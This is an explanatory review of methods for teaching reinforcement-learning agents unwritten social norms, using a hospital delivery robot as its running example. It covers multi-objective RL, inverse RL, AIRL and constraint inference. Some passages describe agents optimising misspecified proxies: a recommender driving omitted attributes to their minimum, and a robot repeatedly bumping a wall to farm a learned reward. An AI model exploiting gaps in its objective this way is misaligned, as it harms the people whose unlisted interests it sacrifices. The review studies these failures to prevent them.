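# Learning unstated social norms in reward-maximising agents with multi-objective reinforcement learning

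## Why a reward-maximising agent breaks norms nobody wrote down

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to what happens in the agent's surroundings, and it usually covers the agent's job, such as delivering parcels, scoring points or saving energy. People who share those surroundings also expect the agent to wait its turn, keep quiet on a hospital ward at night and leave other people's things where they are, but the reward includes very little of this. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, a variant that keeps several rewards separate instead of merging them into one number, lets designers train an agent on both the job and these expectations, provided that someone can first find out what the expectations are.

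### The agent, its policy and its return

A hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward (the robot and its numbers are made up for illustration). At each step, the state consists of the robot's position, its load and the people in the corridor. The robot picks an action, such as rolling forward or turning. The state then changes, and the robot receives a number called the task reward, which might be a positive amount on delivery minus a small amount for every second on the way. Researchers call this model a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to its main assumption, that the odds of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

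The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. Peschl (2021), in *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, a thesis on teaching norms to learning agents, treats the policy as a function that gives a probability for each action in each state. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad 0<\gamma\le 1$$

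Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and T is the length of the episode. The discount factor γ shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at step 3 counts as 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29. With γ close to 1, a reward at the end of the trip counts almost as much as one in the next metre.

The agent learns by trying actions, comparing their returns and shifting its policy towards the actions with higher returns. A policy that returns 10 replaces one that returns 7, whatever else differs between them.

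### Norms, and what makes one implicit

A norm is a group's shared expectation about what one ought or ought not to do in a situation. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, distinguishes three kinds: legal norms, such as traffic law for self-driving cars; social norms, such as queuing; and ethical norms, such as fairness in automated decisions. Legal and social norms differ mainly in what sustains them. Officials and courts enforce legal norms, while social norms last because people follow them and disapprove of those who do not. Safety norms are defined by their purpose, which is to prevent injury, and can be legal, such as a speed limit, or social, such as warning a colleague about a wet floor.

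A norm is implicit when it appears in people's behaviour or judgements but not in the agent's reward or rules. The same norm can therefore be implicit for one agent and not for another. A printed fire regulation is still implicit for a robot if neither its reward nor its rules include it. Queuing norms are usually implicit partly because hardly anybody has written them down.

Writing the norms down works up to a point, but Peschl notes that normative behaviour is very hard to specify formally, even though it is easy to observe in records of human decisions. Alcaraz stresses that norms also vary across cultures and situations. For example, a porter with a linen trolley must respect a queue in a corridor, but the same queue will part for a team running to a cardiac arrest. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers on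 making artificial agents act in line with human values. Among the risks that dominated the literature on autonomous agents, it lists unpredictability, meaning that people cannot foresee every situation such an agent will get into. Designers therefore cannot list the norms for every situation in advance.

### Keeping the task and the norm apart

Suppose a queue of patients stretches across the robot's corridor. The robot can push through it, steer around it, or take the long way through another wing. Pushing through is quickest, but it shoves two people out of their places, and they mind. We can give every route two returns, one for the task and one for the norm, where the norm return loses one point for each person displaced.

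| Route | Task return | Norm return | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the queue | 10 | −2 | Yes |
| Around the queue | 7 | 0 | Yes |
| The long way | 5 | 0 | No |

A robot that has only the task reward compares 10, 7 and 5, and drives through the queue. Its learning algorithm works correctly, but its calculation leaves out the column with the −2.

Giving norms their own rewards turns the model into a multi-objective Markov decision process, in which each step yields a list of rewards, one per objective. A policy then has a list of expected returns, $\mathbf{v}^\pi=(v_1^\pi,\dots,v_m^\pi)$, where m is the number of objectives. Peschl's *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) models the norm problem this way. The designer knows the task rewards from the start, and the agent has to learn the rewards that represent norms.

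Lists are harder to rank than numbers. The usual way out is scalarisation, which turns the list into one number, most often by a weighted sum:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}^\pi = w_1v_1^\pi+\dots+w_mv_m^\pi$$

Each weight w sets how much its objective counts. If the task and the norm each have a weight of 1, the three routes score 8, 7 and 5, so the robot still pushes through. If the norm's weight is 2 instead, the scores become 6, 7 and 5, and the robot goes around. So including the norm in the reward does not guarantee that the robot will follow it.

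Some comparisons need no weights at all. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, which *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, a 2022 paper on reusing learned policies, writes as

$$\mathbf{v}^{\pi}\succ_p\mathbf{v}^{\pi'}\iff(\forall i: v_i^{\pi}\ge v_i^{\pi'})\wedge(\exists i: v_i^{\pi}>v_i^{\pi'})$$

A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy dominates it, and the set of all such policies is the Pareto front. Going around the queue dominates the long way, because the two tie on the norm and the first is better on the task. Neither of the two remaining routes dominates the other, because one is faster and the other is more polite. Peschl's thesis describes an efficient policy as one that no other policy strictly improves upon in all objectives. Taken literally, this definition would also count the long way as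 efficient, since no route beats it on the norm.

The convex coverage set contains the Pareto-optimal policies that some weighted sum would select. It is by definition a subset of the Pareto front, as *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, and can be a strict one. The routes through and around the queue both belong to it, since weights of 1 and 2 on the norm selected them. A fourth route that squeezed past the tail of the queue, with returns of 8 and −1.5, would be Pareto-optimal because none of the other three dominates it. But no pair of weights would select it, because any weight on the norm high enough for squeezing past to beat pushing through also makes going around beat both.

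A robot that tosses a coin before each trip, pushing through on half of them and going around on the other half, averages 8.5 and −1, which is better than this fourth route on both counts. Partly for such reasons, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes that computing the whole Pareto front is often unnecessary and that in many cases a convex coverage set is enough. A good average may not be good enough for a norm, however, because going around on one trip does little for the patients the robot shoves on another.

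A designer could skip the list and write a single reward that already accounts for the norm. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe how engineers assign rewards and penalties, train the agent, look at what it does, and adjust the numbers until the result seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineers end up making trade-offs that other people should make, and that the finished agent cannot explain its decisions. If a household robot breaks a vase, a single-number agent can only report that swerving would have reduced its value by, say, 3.451 units. An agent with separate objectives could report that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of bumping the dog by 0.5%. Its owner can then tell whether they disagree with the estimate or the priority. Hayes and colleagues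 also cite two studies of controlling a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study combined both aims into one reward and got acceptable results. The later one compared policies from several ways of combining the aims and found some that were better.

### Omission is not neutrality

Leaving a norm out of the weighted sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so any gain on the task, however small, outweighs any breach of the norm, however large. If the reward has no term for queues, the robot will push through one whenever doing so improves its task score, even if it saves only a tenth of a second. The robot is therefore not neutral in the way a person with no opinion about queues is, since that person might push through or might not.

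*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how much damage this can do. In its model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. Because resources are limited, only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with each attribute, so the attributes cannot all increase forever. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only some of the L attributes, and the robot keeps raising the proxy's value until it is as close as possible to the maximum that resources allow.

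Their first theorem states that if this process settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. To prove this, suppose one missing attribute had stopped above its minimum. The robot could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, so it would not have stopped there.

Their example is a content recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As an illustration, suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, which uses the whole budget and gives a utility of 16. As it shifts resources towards the proxy, it can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility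 reaches its maximum of 20. Someone who watched only this first part of the run would think the system was a success. But the proxy is only 10 at that point, so the system keeps shifting resources until it settles near 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The proxy and utility are then both about 14.1, which leaves utility lower than it was at the start.

The floor of zero limits the loss in that example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, which covers lower floors, requires that for every level of utility, the possible states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any level of utility, however bad, and any proxy that omits an attribute, optimisation will eventually reduce the person's utility to that level or below if the floor under an omitted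 attribute is low enough. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. It tends to hold where returns diminish, so that each further gain in one attribute is worth less than the last or requires giving up more of the others.

How far these results apply to norms depends on their assumptions. The task and the norm have to compete for something. In the hospital they compete for corridor space and other people's time, but a robot can follow many norms without doing its task any worse, and the theorems don't imply that it will break those. The objective also has to stay fixed, and the optimiser has to be strong enough to optimise it fully. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the paper among several that discuss limiting an agent's optimising power as a safeguard against badly specified objectives. Finally, losses can be unbounded only if utility can fall very low.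 Shoving two patients out of a queue is a small and bounded harm, so the first theorem is more relevant to everyday norms. It implies that the robot will give up whatever the reward omits, as far as doing so helps the task.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute constant. A suitably chosen proxy then rises only when utility does, but the robot must avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed for it. The second is for the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot may waste resources at will, the person can guarantee no better result than switching it off at once. If it sacrifices unmentioned attributes only to serve the proxy, the person can secure steady improvement by always naming the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. This works only if the robot does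 not change the world faster than the person can respond. It also assumes that the person knows what matters at each moment and can put it into an objective. For unwritten norms, that knowledge is spread across a community, and much of it has never been put into words.

### How people fill the gaps in a contract

Employers face a similar problem and mostly cope with it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. Economists call a contract complete when it specifies what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, and they have long accepted that such contracts are routinely impossible to write. Drafters cannot think of everything, covering more cases takes time and money, and courts could not verify some of what the drafters care about. Each reason has a counterpart in reward design: unforeseen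 side effects, the cost of engineering, and goals that no known learning method can capture. The paper concludes that gaps in a reward are predictable and largely unavoidable, and so don't indicate careless work.

Filling only the easy gaps in the reward can make matters worse. This argument draws on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that strong incentives on a measurable task pull effort away from tasks that nobody can measure. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores teaches to the test. The same logic suggests that a larger bonus for fast delivery would make the hospital robot ruder, and that a designer may do better to reward speed less than the job seems to call for.

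Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and social norms supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a case from the AI safety literature in which a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room, and then a vase of water is placed in its path. The robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A worker paid per box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases, would walk around it. Lawyers would say that her contract has an implied term against breaking the vase. She knows roughly what could happen if she breached it. She could have her pay docked, lose the job, damage her reputation, or feel uncomfortable about having done something stupid. Some implied terms come from law and the courts, and others come from cultural norms that a group has settled through repeated dealings and discussion.

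Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a penalty for broken vases would not solve the problem, and they give good counterexamples. If the boxes contain medical supplies for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider writing a community's norms into the machine one by one as hopeless as writing the complete contract. They propose that the robot should learn to predict which acts the people around it would judge wrongful in the given context, and should count that predicted judgement as a loss. They distinguish this from learning individual preferences, because a norm is a pattern in a group. Asking each patient how much he minds being overtaken will not necessarily reveal the rule of the queue.

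Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue by analogy and do not test the argument on an agent. They call their central claim, that robust alignment will need such outside resources, a conjecture. The analogy is also weakest on an important point, the effect of punishment. The hired worker has interests of her own, so dismissal and disgrace hurt her. A robot has no wages to lose, and disapproval changes its behaviour only if a designer has made it affect the reward or limit the choice of actions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognise this and look to guilt and shame as the model, since people carry those penalties inside them. The analogy does establish that the missing terms can be found in how the surrounding community behaves and what it punishes.

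### What the designer has to decide

The designer of the hospital robot faces a series of choices, and the early ones constrain the later ones. They first need evidence of the norm. This could be recordings of porters walking the same corridor, from which inverse reinforcement learning can infer a reward, or it could be written rules, patients' complaints, or people's comparisons of two filmed trips. The designer then has to turn the evidence into a form the robot can use, such as a second reward that loses a point for each person displaced, or a constraint that forbids displacing anyone, however much reward that would earn.

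Another choice is how strongly the norm constrains the task. A robot that maximises a weighted sum of the two will push through the queue if its delivery is urgent enough, with the chosen weight setting the threshold, whereas a robot that ranks the norm strictly above the task never will. The strict ranking looks attractive for routine medicines but not for blood on its way to an operating theatre, so the designer must decide which kind of errand the robot is for, or have it tell them apart.

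People may also disagree about what the norm is. Nurses may want the robot to go first because patients on the ward are waiting, while the people in the queue may disagree. Finally, someone has to check what the robot has learned. A robot that steers around the queue in the test corridor may have learned to respect queues or just to keep to the left-hand wall, and the two look identical until the queue forms on the left.

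## Learning a norm as a reward from demonstrations

The hospital's porters seldom push through a queue, so recordings of their trips contain the norm even if no porter could put it into words. The most direct way to use the recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains the robot to choose the action the porters chose in each state. But the porters were not doing the robot's job, and a cloned policy does not show which parts of their behaviour to keep when the job changes. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that would explain the porters' behaviour, and the designer can then add this reward to the robot's task as a second objective.

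### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Many current methods build on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It assumes that people choose better behaviour more often than worse behaviour, but not always. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions, and let r_θ be a reward function with adjustable parameters θ. The model gives each trajectory the probability

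$$p_\theta(\tau)\;\propto\;p(s_0)\prod_{t}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\exp\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

The environment determines the first two factors, the chances of the starting state and of each change of state. The reward enters through the exponential, so if two trips are equally feasible and one earns one more unit of reward, the model makes it about 2.7 times as likely. Learning means finding the θ that makes the recorded trips most probable. Entropy measures how evenly choices are spread over the options, and the demonstrator in this model collects reward while keeping its choices as varied as it can.

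Take the three routes past the queue, and suppose that the reward has a single parameter, a cost of θ for each person displaced. Pushing through displaces two people and the other routes displace nobody, so the three probabilities are proportional to $e^{-2\theta}$, 1 and 1. In 100 recorded trips, the porters push through twice, which makes 0.04 people displaced per trip. With θ = 0 the model expects one trip in three to go through the queue, or 0.67 people displaced per trip. Raising θ narrows the gap, and the two figures agree at θ ≈ 1.6. The general rule has the same form:

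$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The first average is over the recordings $\mathcal D$, and the second is over the trips the model predicts. Learning stops when the two averages match for every quantity the reward depends on.

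The second average takes more computation than the first. Listing three routes is easy, but an agent that chooses among nine actions at each of 75 steps has more than 10⁷¹ possible action sequences.

### The adversarial version

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get round the sum by training two models against each other. One is the agent's policy π, which produces trips. The other is a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a given step came from the demonstrations and not from the policy. The method, AIRL for short, gives the discriminator a special form:

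$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The agent already knows π(a|s), its own probability of taking action a in state s, so the discriminator only has to learn the function f, usually with a neural network. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trips.
2. Adjust f so that the discriminator better separates the demonstrators' steps from the policy's.
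3. Give each of the policy's steps the reward log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on that reward with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Because D/(1 − D) equals exp(f)/π, the reward in the third step simplifies to f − log π. The f term rewards the agent for acting like the demonstrators. The −log π term gives a larger reward for actions the policy seldom takes, which keeps the agent's behaviour from becoming less varied than the demonstrators' behaviour.

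Suppose that porters who meet a queue steer around it 90% of the time and push through 10% of the time, while the robot currently steers around it 30% of the time and pushes through 70% of the time. If both meet queues equally often, a fully trained discriminator outputs 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75 for steering around and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125 for pushing through. The rewards are then 1.10 and −1.95, and the policy shifts towards steering around. Once the robot steers around queues 90% of the time, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both actions and both rewards are zero, so the policy stops shifting.

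At that point f(s,a) equals the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrators take a in s. Fu and colleagues show that this is the advantage function of the demonstrators' policy, which measures how much the value of an action exceeds the value of the state. In the example, f is −0.11 for steering around and −2.30 for pushing through. The difference measures how strongly porters prefer steering around, but not whether they do so because they care about the people in the queue or because their trolleys are hard to push through a crowd.

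### Two early ways to join a norm to a task

Other researchers were already combining human behaviour with a separate task reward, using simpler tools. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing. On that assumption, a designer can use recordings of people shopping, jogging or wandering about, which are much cheaper to collect than recordings of people doing the robot's job.

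Their method estimates from the recordings how likely people are to take each action in each state, written P_H, and compares this with the agent's own probability P_Q. It then adds a bonus or penalty to the task reward:

$$H(s,a)=\begin{cases}-c_n\,D_{\mathrm{KL}} & \text{if } P_Q>P_H \text{ and } P_H<\tau_n\\ +c_p\,D_{\mathrm{KL}} & \text{if } P_Q<P_H \text{ and } P_H>\tau_p\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

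D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The constants c_n and c_p set the size of the penalty and the bonus. The threshold τ_n is close to zero and τ_p is high, so the agent receives a penalty for actions people almost never take, a bonus for actions they almost always take, and neither for actions that are only unusual.

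Wu and Lin tested this in three small simulations. In the first, a robot crosses a 10 × 10 room to fetch milk, with 16 babies on the floor, five of them crying. The task reward gives 20 for the milk and subtracts 1 for every other step, so the babies don't affect it, and 48,620 routes are equally short. With shaping, the robot ran over fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones. It even comforted more than the simulated people did, because they reacted only to babies next to them while the robot planned its whole route. In the second test, a car learned to avoid injured cats on the road without a significant rise in collisions. In the third, the car had to drive towards confused elderly people to pick them up, rather than avoid them. With shaping, it rescued many more of them but scored slightly worse on its driving task.

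These tests used programs to simulate people, for example a random walk that obeyed the rules about babies with a probability of 0.95. They therefore establish that shaping can recover a rule from noisy behaviour that contains it, but not that recordings of real people contain such rules as cleanly. The assumption that a very rare act is wrong can also fail, since running to a cardiac arrest is rare but right.

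In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) train separate policies for the task and the norm. They train the task policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the norm policy on a reward inferred from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning. At every step, the choice of which policy acts is made by a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses among a few options based on the current situation and learns from the payoff. For each policy, the bandit keeps a probability distribution over how well that policy will do in a given situation. It samples a value from each distribution, lets the policy with the higher value act, and updates that policy's distribution with the resulting payoff. The payoff is a weighted combination of the task reward and the reward inferred from demonstrations.

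The researchers tested this method on Pac-Man, where the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts, except when the ghosts are "scared" and eating them earns 200 points. The demonstrations followed a norm against eating any ghosts, even scared ones. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), the resulting agent did well in the game without eating ghosts. An observer can also see which policy is in control at each moment. However, every action comes from one policy or the other, so the agent cannot pick a compromise that neither policy would select.

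### Peschl's method

Both forerunners need a small set of states or features that someone has written by hand. In the 2021 paper, Peschl replaces these with AIRL's neural networks and trains a single policy on both objectives at once. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\lambda\big(f(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)+(1-\lambda)\,r_0(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here r₀ is the task reward and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the norm. With λ = 1 this is plain AIRL, and with λ = 0 it is plain reinforcement learning.

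The first term amounts to a penalty for departing from the demonstrators' behaviour. To see why, compare two probabilities of the same trip τ. Under the agent's policy, the probability is the product of the environment's factors and the agent's choices π(a|s). Under the maximum-entropy model with reward f, it is the product of the same environmental factors and exp f, divided by a constant Z that makes all the probabilities add up to one. In the ratio of the two, the environment's factors cancel. Leaving discounting aside,

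$$\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{p_f(\tau)}=\sum_t\big(\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-f(s_t,a_t)\big)+\log Z$$

The average of the left-hand side over the agent's own trips is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's behaviour and the demonstrators' behaviour as f models it. For a given f, Z does not depend on the policy, so maximising the original objective is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_0(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,p_f(\tau)\big)$$

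At λ = 0.1 the divergence is multiplied by 1/9, so each unit of it is as bad for the agent as losing about 0.11 units of task reward. The divergence is an average over the agent's trips, not the demonstrators', so it penalises the agent heavily for doing things the demonstrators would hardly ever do, but much less for leaving out some of the things they do. A large enough task reward can still outweigh this penalty, which is a reason to consider learning hard constraints instead.

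Peschl tested the method in a simulated burning warehouse, a small grid where the agent's task is to spend as much time as possible on one goal tile. The tile could stand for calling the fire brigade or putting out the fire. Lost workers wander the grid, and the agent saves one by moving onto the worker's square within the 100-step episode. It earns no task reward for doing so. The agent received ten demonstrations in which a human mostly headed for the workers and ignored the goal tile, and it trained for one million steps at each of several values of λ. At λ = 0.1, it both saved workers and pursued its goal.

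The demonstrators ignored the goal tile, so every step the agent spends there departs from their behaviour. The penalty therefore discourages the task as well as the neglect of workers, and the method works only if λ is small enough that the agent still does the task but large enough that it does not neglect workers. An advantage is that the demonstrators did not have to know how to do the agent's job. Peschl calls the results preliminary. They come from one toy environment in a two-page conference abstract, and Peschl acknowledges that a designer could easily have written the norm into the reward.

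The later thesis examines a similar warehouse more closely, with six workers and 75 steps. Peschl first learned the norm's reward, then trained a new agent on a weighted sum of that reward and the task reward. Another program generated the demonstrations, so Peschl could compare sets of 10, 50, 500 and 2,000. Even with ten, the imitating agent saved nearly all the workers. But with 10 or 50, the discriminator memorised the demonstrations and classified almost any new step as the agent's, however well the agent behaved. It took about 500 demonstrations before the discriminator could no longer tell the agent's steps from the demonstrated ones. Good imitation is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is sound.

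### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it could explain every demonstration. The maximum-entropy model rules out this explanation because a demonstrator without preferences would act at random, but other ambiguities remain.

One problem is the scale of the learned reward. In the queue example, two breaches in 100 trips gave a penalty of 1.6 per displaced person. One breach in 1,000 would give 3.1, because those porters follow the norm more consistently, even though being displaced is no worse for the people in their queues. An agent that follows only the learned reward would behave well with either number, but an agent that weighs it against a task would act as if the harm had doubled. Neural networks add further noise. When Peschl repeated AIRL on the same small set of demonstrations with different random seeds, the size of the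 learned rewards varied widely. In the warehouse, a weight of about 0.2 on the task gave good results, but at 0.15 the agent spent much less time on its goal, and at 0.25 it no longer saved everyone. A weight that works after one run of AIRL may therefore fail after another.

Another ambiguity, reward shaping, remains hidden until the surroundings change. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r by

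$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the next state. This leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, let Φ be 5 at a certain doorway and 0 elsewhere, without discounting. The robot gains 5 on entering the doorway and loses 5 on leaving it, so no route profits. Demonstrations cannot reveal whether the learned reward contains such a term.

Suppose the learned reward gives 5 points for the action "turn left here", because turning left used to lead to the doorway. Builders then wall up the passage. The robot can now turn left, bump into the wall and collect 5 points again and again, because it stays where it is and never passes through the doorway, where it would lose the points.

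Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the problem disappears if the true reward and the learned one both depend only on the current state. They therefore split f into a state reward, g(s), and a shaping term that designers can discard after training. In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and they then disabled and shrank two of its legs. An agent trained from scratch on the state-only reward learned to crawl forwards and scored 130.3, against 315.5 for an agent trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the undamaged ant scored −58.8 and did not move forwards.

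This remedy works better for goals such as reaching a place than for many norms. A robot may stand at the front of a queue if it has waited but not if it has pushed in, and a reward based on its position has the same value in both cases unless the state also records who came first. The 2021 warehouse agent used the unrestricted f(s,a), the version that Fu and colleagues recommend for imitation but not for recovering a reward.

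### When the reward depends on its training partner

AIRL trains f together with a policy, and f may not work well without that policy. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) describe a method for choosing the weights through people's comparisons of behaviour. They found that performance fell when they trained new policies on finished AIRL rewards, and they take this as a sign that the rewards are entangled with the states the original policy visited.

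The discriminator's formula suggests how this can happen. If demonstrators and policy do not visit the same states equally often, a perfectly trained discriminator gives

$$\exp f(s,a)=\pi_E(a\mid s)\,\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}$$

where π_E is the demonstrators' policy, and ρ_E and ρ_π are the shares of time that the demonstrators and the current policy spend in state s. The fraction has nothing to do with any norm. It raises the reward wherever the current policy goes too seldom, and lowers it wherever the policy goes too often. During joint training this is useful, because f keeps changing as the policy does. A new policy trained on a frozen f follows corrections for someone else's mistakes, and it may also reach states for which f had no training data. The damage need not be fatal, since the agent in Peschl's thesis also trained on a frozen reward and still saved all the workers at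 the right weight.

### Norms, habits and the demonstrator's own goals

Even a perfect learning algorithm would recover everything that shaped the demonstrations, not only the norms. For the Pac-Man experiment, *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* reports that inverse reinforcement learning extracted rewards of about +0.003 for eating a dot, +0.55 for clearing the maze, −0.97 for running into a dangerous ghost and −0.23 for eating a scared one. Only the last reflects the norm, while the rest come from the demonstrators' wish to win and stay alive. The penalty for running into a dangerous ghost is about four times the penalty for breaking the norm. Adding this learned reward to the game's score would count part of the task twice.

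Wu and Lin address this by recording people with many different aims to identify what their behaviour has in common. This should filter out individual goals but not shared habits. If all porters avoid one corridor because its floor is uneven, the robot will learn to avoid it as if it were forbidden.

Demonstrators may also disagree. Suppose that half the porters always push through the queue and half never do. Pushing through then occurs on 50 trips out of 100, more than the one in three that the one-parameter model predicts for indifferent people. The fitted value is θ = −0.35, which rewards the robot for displacing people, although no porter wants that. The porters who push through are in a hurry, but the model has no term for time, so it attributes their choice to the number of people displaced. Adding a term for time would remove the negative sign, but the fitted reward would still be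 an average that matches neither group of porters. Peschl assumes that the demonstrated norms are consistent with one another and expects inaccurate rewards where they are not.

### Do learned rewards carry over to new places?

Recent theory links how well a learned reward transfers to how varied the demonstrations are. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) study what a learner can guarantee when it sees samples of an expert's behaviour rather than the full policy. Under their conditions, one expert in one environment is enough to learn a reward that still works after small changes in how actions affect the state. For arbitrary changes, their guarantee requires at least two experts with the same reward in sufficiently different environments.

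*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose where the expert demonstrates. The algorithm estimates which parts of the reward remain uncertain and selects the environment where a demonstration would reveal most about them. In the available environments, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. Any other environment can have an additional error from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and further demonstrations cannot reduce this error.

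In one experiment, each method learned from 100 demonstrations in a pool of ten randomly generated environments and was tested on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest shortfall from the expert's performance, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. Any two environments in the evenly varied pools differed strongly in what they revealed about the reward, while the unevenly varied pools contained some near-duplicates and some clearly different ones.

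| What the agent learned | Evenly varied pool | Unevenly varied pool |
|---|---|---|
| Copied behaviour, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied behaviour, varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward, all ten environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, most informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward learned in a single environment did worse in new environments than copying the demonstrations, which contradicts the usual argument for inferring rewards. Learned rewards did better than copying only when the demonstrations came from several environments, and when the pool of environments was uneven, the results depended heavily on which ones were chosen. In a second experiment, with mazes, the algorithm often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that it has no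 preference among the remaining squares.

These environments had 20 to 49 states, and the expert was a program that acted almost optimally on a simple reward. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems and neural-network rewards to future work. Their method also requires that rearranging the surroundings be easier than collecting another demonstration. This is true of simulated mazes and objects on a laboratory bench, but hardly of a working hospital.

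## Learning a norm as a limit on behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning recovers everything the demonstrators cared about, including both the task and the norm. Often the designer already knows the task reward, so constraint inference takes it as given and looks for the limit that best explains why people pass up reward. For example, if porters want to deliver quickly but never cross a queue that lies on the quickest route, they are giving up time, probably because they respect a limit.

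Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) illustrate the idea with a cartoon in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent earns more the sooner it reaches a goal, and two bridges lead there. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion occupies it. The simulator in which the agent trains has no lion. An agent that watched an expert take the upper bridge could conclude that it should avoid the lower one, without learning why. They argue that most reward functions amount to an instruction to do one thing while avoiding certain others, and that only the first part is easy to write down.

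### Constrained decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process adds two things to the ordinary model: a cost c for each state and action, and a budget α, which is the threshold that the expected total cost may not exceed. The agent then solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\alpha$$

Let the hospital robot's cost be 1 for each person it displaces. With α = 0, the constraint is hard: the robot may never push through the queue, so it goes around and earns 7. With α = 0.1, it may displace one person every ten trips on average. Pushing through displaces two people, so the best policy does it on one trip in 20 and earns 7.15 on average. The budget limits only the average, so the robot still displaces two people each time it pushes through.

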